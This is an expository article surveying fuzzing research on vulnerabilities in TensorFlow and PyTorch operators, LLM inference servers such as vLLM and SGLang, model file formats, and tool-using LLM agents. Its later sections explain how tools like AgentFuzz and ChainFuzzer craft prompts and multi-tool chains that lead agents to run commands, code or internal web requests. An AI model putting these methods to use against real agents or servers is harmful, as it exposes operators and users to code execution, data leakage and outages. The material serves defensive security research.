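- Validation constraints are the conditions in the operator's own checks. There were 1,519, of which 281 relate two parameters to each other.
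- Logical constraints come from if-else branches, which determine which part of the code runs. There were 98.

ConFL finds the validation and logical constraints with taint analysis. It marks every value that comes from a parameter and follows it through the compiled code. If the code tests a marked value and jumps to an error message when the test fails, ConFL records the test as a validation constraint. It translates the constraint back into Python terms, such as "the length of `row_remapping` must equal `num_rows`". Liu and colleagues describe the extraction as automatic and free of prior knowledge, but they chose the six environmental constraints from their own experience.

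ConFL builds templates from these constraints. A control template sets up the environment and the order of the parameters, while a data template describes each parameter's type, shape and value. ConFL fills the template with values that often cause trouble, such as zero, boundary values and very large integers. If the result breaks a constraint, ConFL adjusts it slightly instead of starting again. Finally, it calls the operator from Python and checks whether it crashes.

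For the decision-tree operator, ConFL generated statistics for two nodes that satisfied the rule about `logits_dimension`, then requested node number 4,194,304. The operator didn't check the node number against the number of nodes, so it read memory outside the tensor. Studying existing checks helps ConFL find missing ones because it can then build inputs that avoid early rejection. Extreme values in those inputs test for checks the developers forgot.

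### What ConFL found

Liu and colleagues compared ConFL with Atheris, a general Python fuzzer that they used to generate random inputs. Each tool generated 10,000 inputs for each of the 1,266 operators. About 5% of Atheris's inputs and 28% of ConFL's passed the parameter checks. In 20 minutes of fuzzing, ConFL covered more than three times as many lines of code as Atheris.

ConFL found 84 new vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, all of which received CVE identifiers. Three were rated critical and 13 high, while the other 68 were rated lower. The most common types were out-of-bounds accesses, null pointers, arithmetic errors such as division by zero, integer overflows, and the use of memory after the program had released it. The triggers were mostly simple: an empty dimension, a zero, a negative number or a very large one. An early version for other libraries found three out-of-bounds flaws in PyTorch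 and four vulnerabilities in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's library. The team lists these seven by issue number, without CVE identifiers.

These results are dated, since the team's examples are from 2020 to 2022. The team compared ConFL with DocTer, FreeFuzz, DeepRel and IvySyn on 400 operators but measured only how much code each tool covered, so the results don't show that ConFL finds vulnerabilities the other tools would miss.

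### How many known bugs the fuzzers miss

To estimate how many flaws fuzzers overlook, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues ran FreeFuzz, DeepRel and DocTer on old releases of TensorFlow and PyTorch that contained the 627 known bugs in their benchmark. Only 257 of the bugs were in functions that the fuzzers could test. The three fuzzers together found 22 of these, or about 9%.

The three fuzzers missed some bugs because their oracles were too weak to recognise them. DocTer can recognise only crashes, and none of the tools can detect a memory leak. The fuzzers also test one function at a time, so they miss bugs that appear only when a program calls several functions in sequence. They also tried too few extreme values. The largest integer that FreeFuzz and DeepRel generate is 1,024, and DocTer's boundary values do not include large integers. ConFL triggered the decision-tree flaw with node 4,194,304,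 which suggests that fuzzers can miss significant bugs if they don't try large integers. When the team added a simple generator of extreme values and unusual data types, FreeFuzz and DeepRel each found 12 more bugs and DocTer found 14 more.

The 9% figure probably understates what the methods can do, because the tools sometimes failed to run. DeepRel generated no tests for PyTorch 1.11.0, the release with 50 of its 176 testable bugs, and DocTer generated none for TensorFlow 2.6.0, which had 12 of its 41. The benchmark also includes ordinary logic and performance bugs, so 9% is not a detection rate for vulnerabilities. The team tested only these three fuzzers, so the figure does not apply to ConFL or to newer tools. Still, it is a good reason not to assume a library is safe when a fuzzer stops finding crashes in it.

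### Memory errors on graphics processors

Many operators run on a GPU, where a program can corrupt memory without crashing. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) presents a fuzzer for these errors. Its oracle is compute-sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that can detect invalid GPU memory accesses even when the program does not crash.

GPU-Fuzz covers 13 groups of operators, including convolution and pooling. Two team members spent about a month turning the documentation into 45 constraints. The main one for a convolution relates the output size to the input size:

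*H*<sub>out</sub> = (*H*<sub>in</sub> + 2*P* − *D*(*K* − 1) − 1) / *S* + 1

Here *P* is the padding added at each edge, *K* is the size of the filter, *D* is the spacing between the filter's points, and *S* is the distance the filter moves at each step. For an input of size 128 with *P* = 1, *K* = 5, *D* = 1, and *S* = 1, the output size is (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126.

A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, then chooses the parameters. Solvers tend to return similar solutions, so after each test GPU-Fuzz picks one parameter and forbids its current value. It also forbids other values with the same hash (a scrambled version of the number), which pushes the solver towards quite different combinations. GPU-Fuzz tests the same parameters in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle.

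It found 13 previously unknown bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those were silent, so a crash oracle like DocTer's would have missed them. The other bugs were mostly integer overflows and invalid settings that produced an error or a failed assertion. Developers had confirmed 11 of the 13 bugs and fixed one more by the time the team published its results.

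Li and colleagues also ran GPU-Fuzz and the compiler fuzzer NNSmith on PyTorch five times for four hours each. NNSmith reported an average of 296 bugs per run, most of them numerical mismatches. GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 106, with 26 memory errors and 80 configuration errors. Both averages probably include many failures with the same cause, since the team lists only seven distinct new bugs in PyTorch.

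Li and colleagues argue that such errors are a security risk as well as a reliability problem. A GPU program's instructions are in memory that all its threads share, and earlier research found that GPUs do not stop programs from overwriting executable code. An attacker who controls an out-of-bounds write might therefore change what the program does. The attack is plausible, but the list of 13 bugs describes how each one fails without assessing whether it is exploitable, and it includes no CVE identifiers.

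### Which flaws count as vulnerabilities

Fuzzing researchers and library maintainers often disagree about whether a crashing operator is a vulnerability. TensorFlow's maintainers have themselves changed their position.

An older, undated version of TensorFlow's policy defined vulnerabilities broadly, as any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way". Running out of memory and exiting with a proper error did not count, because the library had behaved correctly.

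TensorFlow's current policy, in a copy from June 2026, recognises vulnerabilities only in uses it describes as safe. It treats models as programs, so users should run a stranger's model, like a stranger's code, only in a sandbox. A memory error in an operator counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". Under the policy, anyone reporting such an error should demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

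The *Security Policy* that came with PyTorch 2.6.0 is similar but less specific. It also treats models as programs. Its section on secure use covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and distributed computing, and says that none of these topics are vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Taken literally, this would exclude every attack that uses a malicious input. But the same section tells users to install the latest security patches to protect themselves from such inputs, so the maintainers presumably do accept some of these flaws as vulnerabilities.

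TensorFlow's current security policy no longer treats some assertion crashes as vulnerabilities. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3100* (2026) describes an old flaw in which an attacker alters a saved model so that loading it makes an assertion fail. Under the older policy this was a vulnerability because TensorFlow terminated uncleanly. NVD's *CVE-2022-23569 Detail* also records a group of assertion failures as ways to deny service. Under the current policy the altered file is an untrusted model, which could already run arbitrary code, so the crash gives the attacker no new abilities. The policy also excludes cases where one model brings down a server that several models share, because operators can limit requests and restart the server. PyTorch's policy on untrusted models leads to the same result.

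Two OSV records give different severity scores to the same crash in PyTorch's max-pooling function. *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) scores it 5.5, but notes that people still doubt the vulnerability exists and refers to PyTorch's policy. *GHSA-3749-ghw9-m3mg* (2025) scores it 3.3. The scores differ because the first record rates the loss of availability as high and the second rates it as low.

The out-of-bounds access in `SparseBincount` would also have been a vulnerability under TensorFlow's older policy. Under the current policy, the call in the advisory is not enough to qualify, because anyone who can write it can already run any Python code. The reporter would have to find a normal model that passes a user's numbers into `values` without checking them, and then exploit it. PyTorch's policy has no specific rule for memory errors in operators. A direct call from the attacker's own code would not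 qualify, for the same reason as in TensorFlow. An error that a user could trigger through someone else's model is harder to classify.

Both projects still treat memory errors as vulnerabilities when they occur in recommended uses. PyTorch's maintainers state in their policy that, to their knowledge, loading a model file with `weights_only=True` is secure. A flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory despite this setting received an advisory in January 2026 and, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a severity score of 8.8.

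The researchers mainly reply that an attacker may need to control only the input, not the model. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes a report in which the finders built a model with a single three-dimensional convolution layer. The model worked on normal inputs, but an input with an empty dimension made an assertion fail and stopped the program. The model was harmless, though with only one layer it might not count as "production-grade".

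Another entry in the same list is a flaw that valid input can trigger. The product of an animated image's frame count, height, width and number of colour channels could overflow a 32-bit integer, and a full-HD screen recording of 346 frames was long enough to cause this. TensorFlow's list describes the flaw as a crash when opening a GIF with several frames. The current policy names GIF as a safe format for untrusted data, so a flaw like this should still count as a vulnerability.

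The maintainers' position is stronger when an attack requires writing a strange operator call, which is what most library fuzzers produce, and the researchers' is stronger when the dangerous argument depends on user data, such as the size of an image or the length of a text. Settling a particular case requires tracing the data from the user to the operator. ConFL and GPU-Fuzz do not do this. Their reports include a call that triggers the flaw, but no deployed model through which an outsider could reach it. Requiring an exploit against Alphabet's models also has a weakness, because a flaw that is unreachable in those models may be reachable in a hospital's or a car maker's. Servers that expose a library to many users, such as inference engines, make the path from outsider to operator much shorter.

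### TensorFlow's advisories after 2022

TensorFlow's numbered security advisories rose from 2 in 2019 to 34 in 2020 and 200 in 2021, then fell to 170 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. A copy of the list from October 2025 has none after 2023. The total since 2018 is 432, which matches the number of TensorFlow CVEs that Liu and colleagues gave in 2023. By that count, ConFL alone accounts for almost a fifth of them.

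Other databases contain a few later entries. The newest year in GitLab's list is 2024. stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow* lists a crash published in July 2024, a May 2025 flaw in the separate TensorFlow Serving software, and a September 2025 entry for a compiled operation that returns random results. The last is a correctness problem, with no memory error in its description. The year in an identifier can also be misleading. For example, PYSEC-2026-3100 is an assertion crash that the developers had already fixed in TensorFlow 2.8.0.

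None of these lists explains the fall. The narrower policy is a likely cause, although neither version states when the rule changed. About 60 of the 170 advisories from 2022 mention a failed assertion in their titles, and many of those would probably not qualify today. The policy would also exclude many of the memory errors, unless the reporters could exploit them through a realistic model.

A few teams also produced most of the reports. Qihoo 360 and Baidu account for most of the advisories from 2021, and at least 42 of those from 2022 credit the Brown University laboratory that built IvySyn. Qihoo 360 reported 15 of the 20 from 2023. The number of advisories would drop sharply if a few such teams moved to other targets or stopped reporting flaws that no longer received a CVE identifier, even if the code stayed the same.

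It is less likely that TensorFlow had no memory errors left to find. GPU-Fuzz found an out-of-bounds read in the convolution operator of TensorFlow 2.20.0, eight minor versions after the last release in the 2023 advisories. The developers confirmed the bug.

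## Vulnerabilities in the servers that run language models

Researchers who fuzz library operators often cannot identify an outsider who could make the call that triggers a bug. With an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, that outsider can be any customer allowed to send requests, and the damage can affect other customers. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with no special access who sends only valid requests through the documented interface.

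### How one request can affect another

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The engine stores them in the key-value cache in GPU memory so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. The engine divides this cache into blocks. When a request ends, its blocks return to a common pool for later requests to use.

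Engines save more time by sharing work between users. With batching, the GPU computes the next token for many requests in one step, which is much faster than serving them one by one. With prefix sharing, requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, use the same cache blocks for that text.

All of this depends on accurate bookkeeping. If the engine confuses two blocks, it may use data computed for one user to answer another. A request that slows the loop driving the whole batch delays every user in that batch, and a batch that breaks an assumption in the code can stop the server. In all these cases, the victim's own request can be ordinary.

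Ordinary bug reports already suggested that testers should look for more than crashes. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorted 929 real bugs from five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, by symptom and cause. According to a summary in *Beyond Microservices* (2026), more than 35% of these bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong outputs or hangs. The same paper describes an analysis of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library in which existing tests had missed most of the bugs, often because the test cases were inadequate. These figures cover bugs of every kind, so they do not show how many an attacker could exploit.

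### Fuzzing with timed requests

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented their Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer (GRIEF). Its input is a trace, which is a list of timed events, whereas earlier fuzzers for AI software mostly generated single calls, prompts or model graphs. For example, GRIEF might send request A at 0 milliseconds and request B at 5, cancel A at 40, and send request C at 42, just as A's cache blocks become free.

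Every request in a trace belongs to a "prompt family" and has an identifier that lets a later event cancel it. Requests in the same family always contain exactly the same text, even in different runs, so if one gets a different answer when other requests surround it, the wording cannot be the reason. GRIEF composes the prompts itself from a common opening and a family-specific ending, which lets it control which requests should share cache blocks.

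It changes traces in three ways:

- Timing mutations keep the events but shift their times, which changes which requests share a batch or arrive while the engine is clearing its cache.
- Event mutations add, remove or alter events, including cancellations, dropped connections and waits. They exercise the code that cleans up after a request.
- Splicing mutations join parts of several traces. GRIEF then adjusts the times, issues new identifiers and deletes any cancellation whose request is no longer there.

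GRIEF monitors response times, request outcomes, resource use and cache events, and uses this feedback to guide some of its splicing. It can line up the part of one trace that fills the cache with the busiest part of another, to put data into shared memory and then disturb it under load.

### Separating a fault from a near-tie

GRIEF's oracle has three stages. The first runs after every trace and checks for visible problems, such as timeouts, very slow first tokens, corrupted outputs, or cache memory that the engine never recovers. A hit only queues the trace, because a busy server produces many odd results that aren't caused by bugs.

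Answers can vary even on a correct server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same prompt can get different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. Computers round their results, and a different batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally likely, when a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

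In the second stage, GRIEF therefore replays the suspicious trace under controlled conditions and records log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. A value of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. The check has three steps:

1. Find *p*, the first position where the original output *y* and the replayed output *y′* differ. If there is none, dismiss the case.
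2. Using the replay's log-probabilities *L<sub>p</sub>* at that position, compute Δ = *L<sub>p</sub>*(*y′<sub>p</sub>*) − *L<sub>p</sub>*(*y<sub>p</sub>*). This is the replayed token's advantage over the original one.
3. If the original token is among the *N* most likely tokens in the replay and Δ is below a tolerance ε, dismiss the case as a near-tie. Otherwise, treat it as a real fault.

Suppose *N* is 5, ε is 0.5, and a user asks about a meeting whose details are in the prompt. The numbers below are invented.

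| Original token | Its log-probability in the replay | Replayed token | Its log-probability | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roughly" | −0.85 | "about" | −0.80 | 0.05 | Near-tie |
| "Friday" | −6.90 | "Tuesday" | −0.02 | 6.88 | Real fault |

In the first row, the replay gives "roughly" a probability of 43% and "about" 45%, so rounding could easily have changed which token was chosen. In the second row, "Tuesday" has a probability of 98% and "Friday" only 0.1%. Rounding is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, so something probably disturbed the original run. Δ is far above the tolerance even if "Friday" is one of the five most likely tokens.

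The rule can also miss real faults. If corrupted data changes which of two close candidates the model selects, GRIEF dismisses the case. Zhao and colleagues accept this because they want to send developers only reproducible problems.

The third stage examines the cache, where the engine allows it. GRIEF tracks each block over its lifetime and checks for signs of a fault, such as requests sharing a block when their different settings should have prevented it. This can expose a fault before any answer changes. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least four of the five repeat runs (two thirds, rounded up).

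### What GRIEF found

The team ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model that makes tests fast. "Confirmed" means the engine's maintainers reproduced the problem and acknowledged it as a bug.

| Type of failure | Found | In vLLM | In SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation between requests | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
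| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The total differs from the one in the paper's abstract, which reports 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed and two with CVE identifiers. In a July article for the University of Maryland, Brachfeld (2026) reports 16 vulnerabilities, 10 confirmed and four with identifiers. The campaign may have continued between these counts, but neither source explains the differences. The best figure to use is the 10 confirmed bugs, which is the same in all three counts, although one of the best-documented findings has since been disputed.

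Zhao and colleagues did not compare GRIEF with a tool that sends random traffic, so it is unclear how much its feedback and directed splicing contribute. They tested two engines on their own machines and did not examine whether the attacks would work against commercial services, which may limit how fast customers send requests or keep customers on separate servers.

### Wrong answers without an error message

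The team tested how a cache fault could affect users by replaying one of the vLLM findings with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault, ten times in each condition. The answers remained stable alongside the normal request, but the triggering request changed some of them without the server reporting an error.

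One problem asks how many baby outfits a mother has after receiving 24, then twice as many, then 15 more. The model correctly answered 87 when it processed the problem alone. When it processed the problem alongside the triggering request, it answered 63 in all ten trials because it left out the first 24. The wrong answers were still fluent and correctly formatted. In another problem, the model first gave the wrong answer, 3,200 trees, and then derived the right one, 1,240, in its explanation.

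In a third, less clear-cut example, the correct answer was 20 cups of chicken feed, and the paper gives the corrupted answer as 40. The model worked out 20 but kept rechecking the calculation until it ran out of space. The evaluation program took the last number in the unfinished text, which was 40. The long, unfinished answer is a real disturbance, but the model never concluded that the answer was 40.

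The paper gives examples like these but does not state what share of the problems the fault affected. To a user, the result looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and Brachfeld notes that people may blame hallucination when the serving software is at fault. An agent that acts on such an answer would get no warning. A tester who saw only the outputs would record prediction errors, although the model itself had not changed. *Ekka* (2026) addresses how developers can diagnose such silent errors automatically.

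### Whether private text leaked

Accounts of this fault disagree about what one user could see of another's data. Zyz3366 (2026) submitted the original report, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, to VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE identifiers. According to the report, vLLM returned cache blocks to the pool without erasing them, and one user's conversation could "appear verbatim" in another's response. Brachfeld likewise writes that in some cases a private prompt appeared in another user's session.

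The paper's experiments do not support Brachfeld's account for the fault that the team replayed. Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the triggering request with a repeated marker string and then with a long series of digits. Each affected victim's corrupted answer stayed bit-for-bit identical. This suggested to them that the fault did not behave like direct text leakage, and that the wrong answer depended on the victim's own prompt and its place in the schedule. Brachfeld may be describing a different finding, but the article does not identify it.

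It is also uncertain whether this fault is a vulnerability. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), notes that its existence is disputed and that the proposed patch did not fix it. An unnamed third party attributes the changed answers to normal batching, in which requests that arrive at different times form batches of different shapes and the GPU rounds differently as a result. GRIEF's replay check is supposed to filter out this kind of harmless variation.

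Some of the published evidence fits this explanation. The victims' answers stayed the same when the attacker's data changed, though they would be expected to change if victims were reading that leftover data. In the outfits problem, the correct and corrupted texts first differ where one has "times" and the other "multiplied", which the model may well have rated almost equally likely, and the wrong sum comes later. The tree problem is harder to explain this way, because the corrupted answer begins with a number that appears nowhere in the normal one.

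The answers stayed the same when a normal request was processed at the same time, which is evidence against the rounding explanation. This evidence would be stronger if the normal request had produced batches of the same shape as the triggering request, but the paper does not report the shapes. It also omits the log-probabilities at the first changed word in these examples, which would help test the explanation. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of batching. If the answers still changed with this setting on, rounding could not be the cause.

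The flaw's severity is also unclear. OSV lists a score of 2.9 (low) and GCVE (2026) lists 6.3 (medium), although both use the same version of CVSS and the same description of the attack. The lower score probably includes a reduction because only a demonstration exploit exists.

### One client that holds up everyone else

In the slowdown experiment, eight clients sent normal requests to a vLLM server while an attacking client repeatedly sent the same kind of valid request, one at a time. The team measured how long the eight normal clients waited for the first token of each answer.

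| | Victim requests that received a first token | Median wait | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms | 26.8 ms |
| During the attack (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s | 30.7 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms | 23.4 ms |

The median wait rose about 1,550-fold by these figures, although the paper's summary gives 1,361-fold. Both numbers understate the problem because they cover only the 16 requests that made any progress. After those, no victim received a first token until the attack stopped. The server kept running and reported no error, so an operator who checked only whether it was up would not have noticed the attack.

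Engineers call this a noisy-neighbour problem, in which one customer's activity degrades the service for others on the same machine. Zhao and colleagues traced a similar run and found that the attacker's requests added work for the CPU, which runs the loop that drives the GPU for all users. The operating system kept interrupting that loop, and the GPU sat idle during the interruptions, so other users were delayed by more than the wait behind a slow request. Fairer scheduling inside vLLM would not directly help, because the scheduler cannot run while its own loop is suspended.

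The experiment ran a small model on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, so an overloaded machine did not cause the result. The attack compromises availability and needs no precise timing. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) describes a denial-of-service flaw in the same version of vLLM, reported by the same VulDB user who reported the cache fault. This may be the flaw that the attack exploits, but the description is too brief to be sure. When the record appeared in May 2026, the developers had not yet accepted a proposed fix.

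### Crashes caused by valid requests

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes and fewer than 200 traces. The crash affects servers that offer LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one base model to different customers or tasks. SGLang keeps several adapters ready and can put requests for different ones in the same batch.

The trace that crashes SGLang has 53 events and combines a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for several adapters at once and a sudden burst of requests for one of them. SGLang can handle each of these conditions alone, but when they coincide, the scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matches the adapters in memory. The next batch fails an assertion, and the server process stops. Replaying the trace crashes a newly started server in about ten seconds.

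The crash comes some time after the requests that cause it, and the server can answer other users normally in between, so developers who rely on its logs look at the wrong moment. GRIEF keeps the whole trace, which developers can replay and shorten until only the events needed to reproduce the crash remain.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a failed assertion in the same SGLang version and the file that manages adapters, so it very probably refers to this crash. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity low, at 2.9, partly because the attack is complex. An ordinary customer can send the requests, so TensorFlow's reason for excluding some assertion crashes, that the attacker must already control the model, does not apply.

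OSV gives a similar flaw in vLLM a much higher score, 7.5 (high). The flaw involves speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026), a set of valid requests could make vLLM select a token number just past the end of the model's vocabulary. vLLM turned this number into −1 and passed it back to the drafting model, which has no such token. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* explains that the worker process then crashes and all clients lose the service until someone restarts it. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw in July 2026. Neither record credits a fuzzer, but GRIEF's traces are designed to find this kind of failure.

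### Clearer cases of data crossing between users

Two other vLLM flaws from 2026 allow data to cross between users. Both come from arithmetic mistakes in GPU code, much like those in library operators. Neither advisory attributes the discovery to fuzzing.

OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes the more serious flaw. A GPU routine multiplies several numbers to find where a request's data begins. If the product is too large for the integer that stores it, it wraps around to a wrong position, and the routine reads the data of another request in the same batch. One user can then receive part or all of the answer meant for another. The developers fixed this in version 0.27.0, in August 2026. Unlike the disputed cache fault, this flaw has an identified cause in the code, a fix, and a description of what the other user receives.

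The other flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026), affects models in GGUF, a file format for compressed models. vLLM reserves enough memory for all the decompressed numbers, but it truncates a size that is too large for its integer type and so fills only part of that memory. The rest keeps its earlier contents, which on a shared server may include data from other users' requests.

GRIEF might not identify either flaw. If the misplaced data changed an answer, the replay check could flag the difference, but the tester would still have to trace it to the faulty multiplication. The integers also overflow only at large sizes, which short synthetic prompts on a very small model may never produce.

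### Files that contain models

An attacker can also attack a server through the model it loads. Many operators download models published by strangers, and the engine has to parse these files before it can answer requests. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) lists six CVE entries for memory corruption during parsing and three for files that make software read or write outside the intended folder. Another seven concern prompt templates, which arrange a conversation before the model reads it and can carry hidden commands for the server to run.

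One of the six parsing flaws was in ggml, the library beneath llama.cpp. ggml reserves memory for each string it reads from a GGUF file. A damaged file could make this fail, but ggml did not check for the failure and used the resulting null pointer, which crashes the program. An ordinary file fuzzer with a crash oracle is well suited to finding such mistakes, because it can corrupt the length fields in a valid file. The TensorFlow and PyTorch maintainers' argument that a model is a program is less convincing for GGUF, which people choose because it is supposed to hold only data.

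Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can run code when a program loads a file, so model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face scan pickle files for dangerous content. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) uses fuzzing to look for discrepancies between implementations of pickle, which amounts to a differential oracle. A discrepancy becomes a vulnerability if a scanner finds nothing wrong with a file, but the program that loads it interprets it differently and runs the attacker's code.

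## Vulnerabilities in language-model agents and their tools

An agent also acts on the language model's text, whereas an inference engine only sends it back to the user. The agent connects the model to tools, which are functions that run commands, query databases or fetch web pages, and the model's output becomes the argument of the command, query or request.

The software around the model sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the user asks for 1 + 1, the model might reply with a short structured text that names a calculator tool and gives "1+1" as the argument. The software reads this reply and calls the tool. If the calculator passes its argument to Python's `eval`, which executes any text as code, it will add the numbers correctly, but it will also execute a program that somebody has sent in place of the sum.

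### Source, path and sink

In a taint-style vulnerability, untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. The source is where the data enters, such as a user's prompt or a web page. The sink is the sensitive operation, such as `eval`, and the path is everything the data passes through in between. Web applications have had such flaws for decades, but in an agent the path is hard to find by reading the code because it goes through the model, which chooses at runtime which tool to call and with what argument.

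The path can also cross several tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable, but if a stranger wrote the file, the stranger's code now runs on the user's machine. The source is the web page, the path is the download and the saved file, and the sink is the tool that runs the file. A tester who checked each tool separately could miss the problem.

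### AgentFuzz

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presented AgentFuzz, a tool that looks for prompts that carry data to a sink. AgentFuzz is unrelated to a 2022 tool of the same name that tests reinforcement learning agents.

AgentFuzz starts with a list of Python functions that run commands or code, send web requests, fill in page templates or query databases. It finds every call to these functions in an agent's code, then traces the calls backwards and records the names of the classes and methods along each chain. Developers usually name a tool after its purpose, so a language model can use these names to write a request that should make the agent choose that tool. For a chain from a calculator to `eval`, the request might be to calculate 3 × (4 + 5).

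AgentFuzz runs each prompt and gives it a score, which determines which prompt it changes next:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the methods that ran match those on the path to the sink. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest distance from the run to the sink, in steps through the program. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same prompt or chain, so that it doesn't get stuck on one.

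Suppose the sink is in a tool that searches documents after checking permissions. The numbers are invented, and *P* is 0 in each case. A prompt that triggers a web search might get *S* = 3 and *D* = 0, for a total of 1.5. One that triggers an ordinary document search might get *S* = 8 and *D* = 0, totaling 4. A prompt that triggers the right tool but stops two steps short of the sink might get *S* = 10 and *D* = 0.5, totaling 5.25.

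The rating can add 5 points and the distance only 0.5, so the order depends mostly on the rating. The team's own tests suggest that this weighting is sensible, because distance alone did little better than random selection. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 with distance alone, and 26 when it picked prompts at random.

If the agent calls the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request. If it calls the right tool but a condition in the code stops the data, AgentFuzz works out a value that meets the condition and puts it into the matching part of the prompt. One real search tool passed part of its input to `eval`, but only if the input contained "source_doc". AgentFuzz can read this condition in the code, whereas random changes to the prompt would be unlikely to meet it.

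During the run, the oracle checks whether a harmless test value, such as an instruction to print the number 1, reaches a sink as code. The tests also had to work when the model refused a suspicious request, because a refusal can hide a flaw in the code.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They spent up to five minutes on each of 828 sinks and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents. Of these, 13 let an attacker run code, 10 let an attacker redirect web requests, and the other 11 involved commands, database queries or templates. The team exploited all 34 by hand on its own server. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that mainly analyses code, found 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms.

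The team reported the flaws to the developers, some of whom were still working on fixes when the paper was submitted. The number of CVE identifiers is 23 in the abstract and the tables, but 27 in one sentence.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz finds 97% of flaws, but they calculated this from only 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. A better indication comes from an inspection of 83 randomly chosen sinks where AgentFuzz had reported no flaw. One was vulnerable, in an agent that stores text from one message and uses it in the next, a pattern AgentFuzz doesn't test. If that rate held for all of the roughly 790 sinks without a finding, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, though a single case is weak evidence.

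*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) uses the same kind of directed fuzzing to find prompts that make an agent use up its resources. Its fuzzer, AgentDoS, found 36 denial-of-service flaws in 16 of 20 agents. The flaws had received 15 CVE identifiers by the time the paper was published.

### ChainFuzzer

ChainFuzzer searches for flaws that take several tools to trigger. It starts from tools that contain a sink and keeps only those whose input can influence what reaches the sink. For example, it excludes a tool that always runs the same command.

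ChainFuzzer works backwards from each remaining tool to tools that could supply its input. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one saves data that the other can later read or run. These rules produce many chains that nobody would use, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index, so a language model removes the implausible ones. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

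ChainFuzzer next writes a step-by-step request to make the agent follow the chain. It compares the tools the agent called with the planned chain and repairs the request where they differ, for example by adding a missing step that creates a file. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the initial request and 95% with the repaired one. A request counts as stable if it works five times in a row.

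ChainFuzzer then puts test data into the user's request or into outside content that a tool reads. It decides whether the run exposed a flaw by a different rule for each kind of sink:

| Sink | Evidence required | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| System command | Text influenced by the test data reaches the function that runs commands | 121 |
| Program code | Such text reaches the function that runs code, and the test code has its expected effect | 79 |
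| Web request | The request goes to an internal address or another chosen test target | 97 |
| Database query | Such text reaches the query, and the database reacts abnormally, for example by returning extra rows | 45 |
| Page template | The template engine evaluates the test expression, and the effect appears in its output | 23 |

The rule for commands, which covers a third of the findings, is the weakest because it counts a finding without requiring any effect. As written, it would also count harmless text that arrives as a correctly quoted file name.

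Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools, 199 of which contained a usable sink. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 candidate chains, wrote stable requests for 2,213 of them, and reported 365 reproducible vulnerabilities in 19 applications. Triggering 302 of these vulnerabilities required several tools, while the other 63 required only one.

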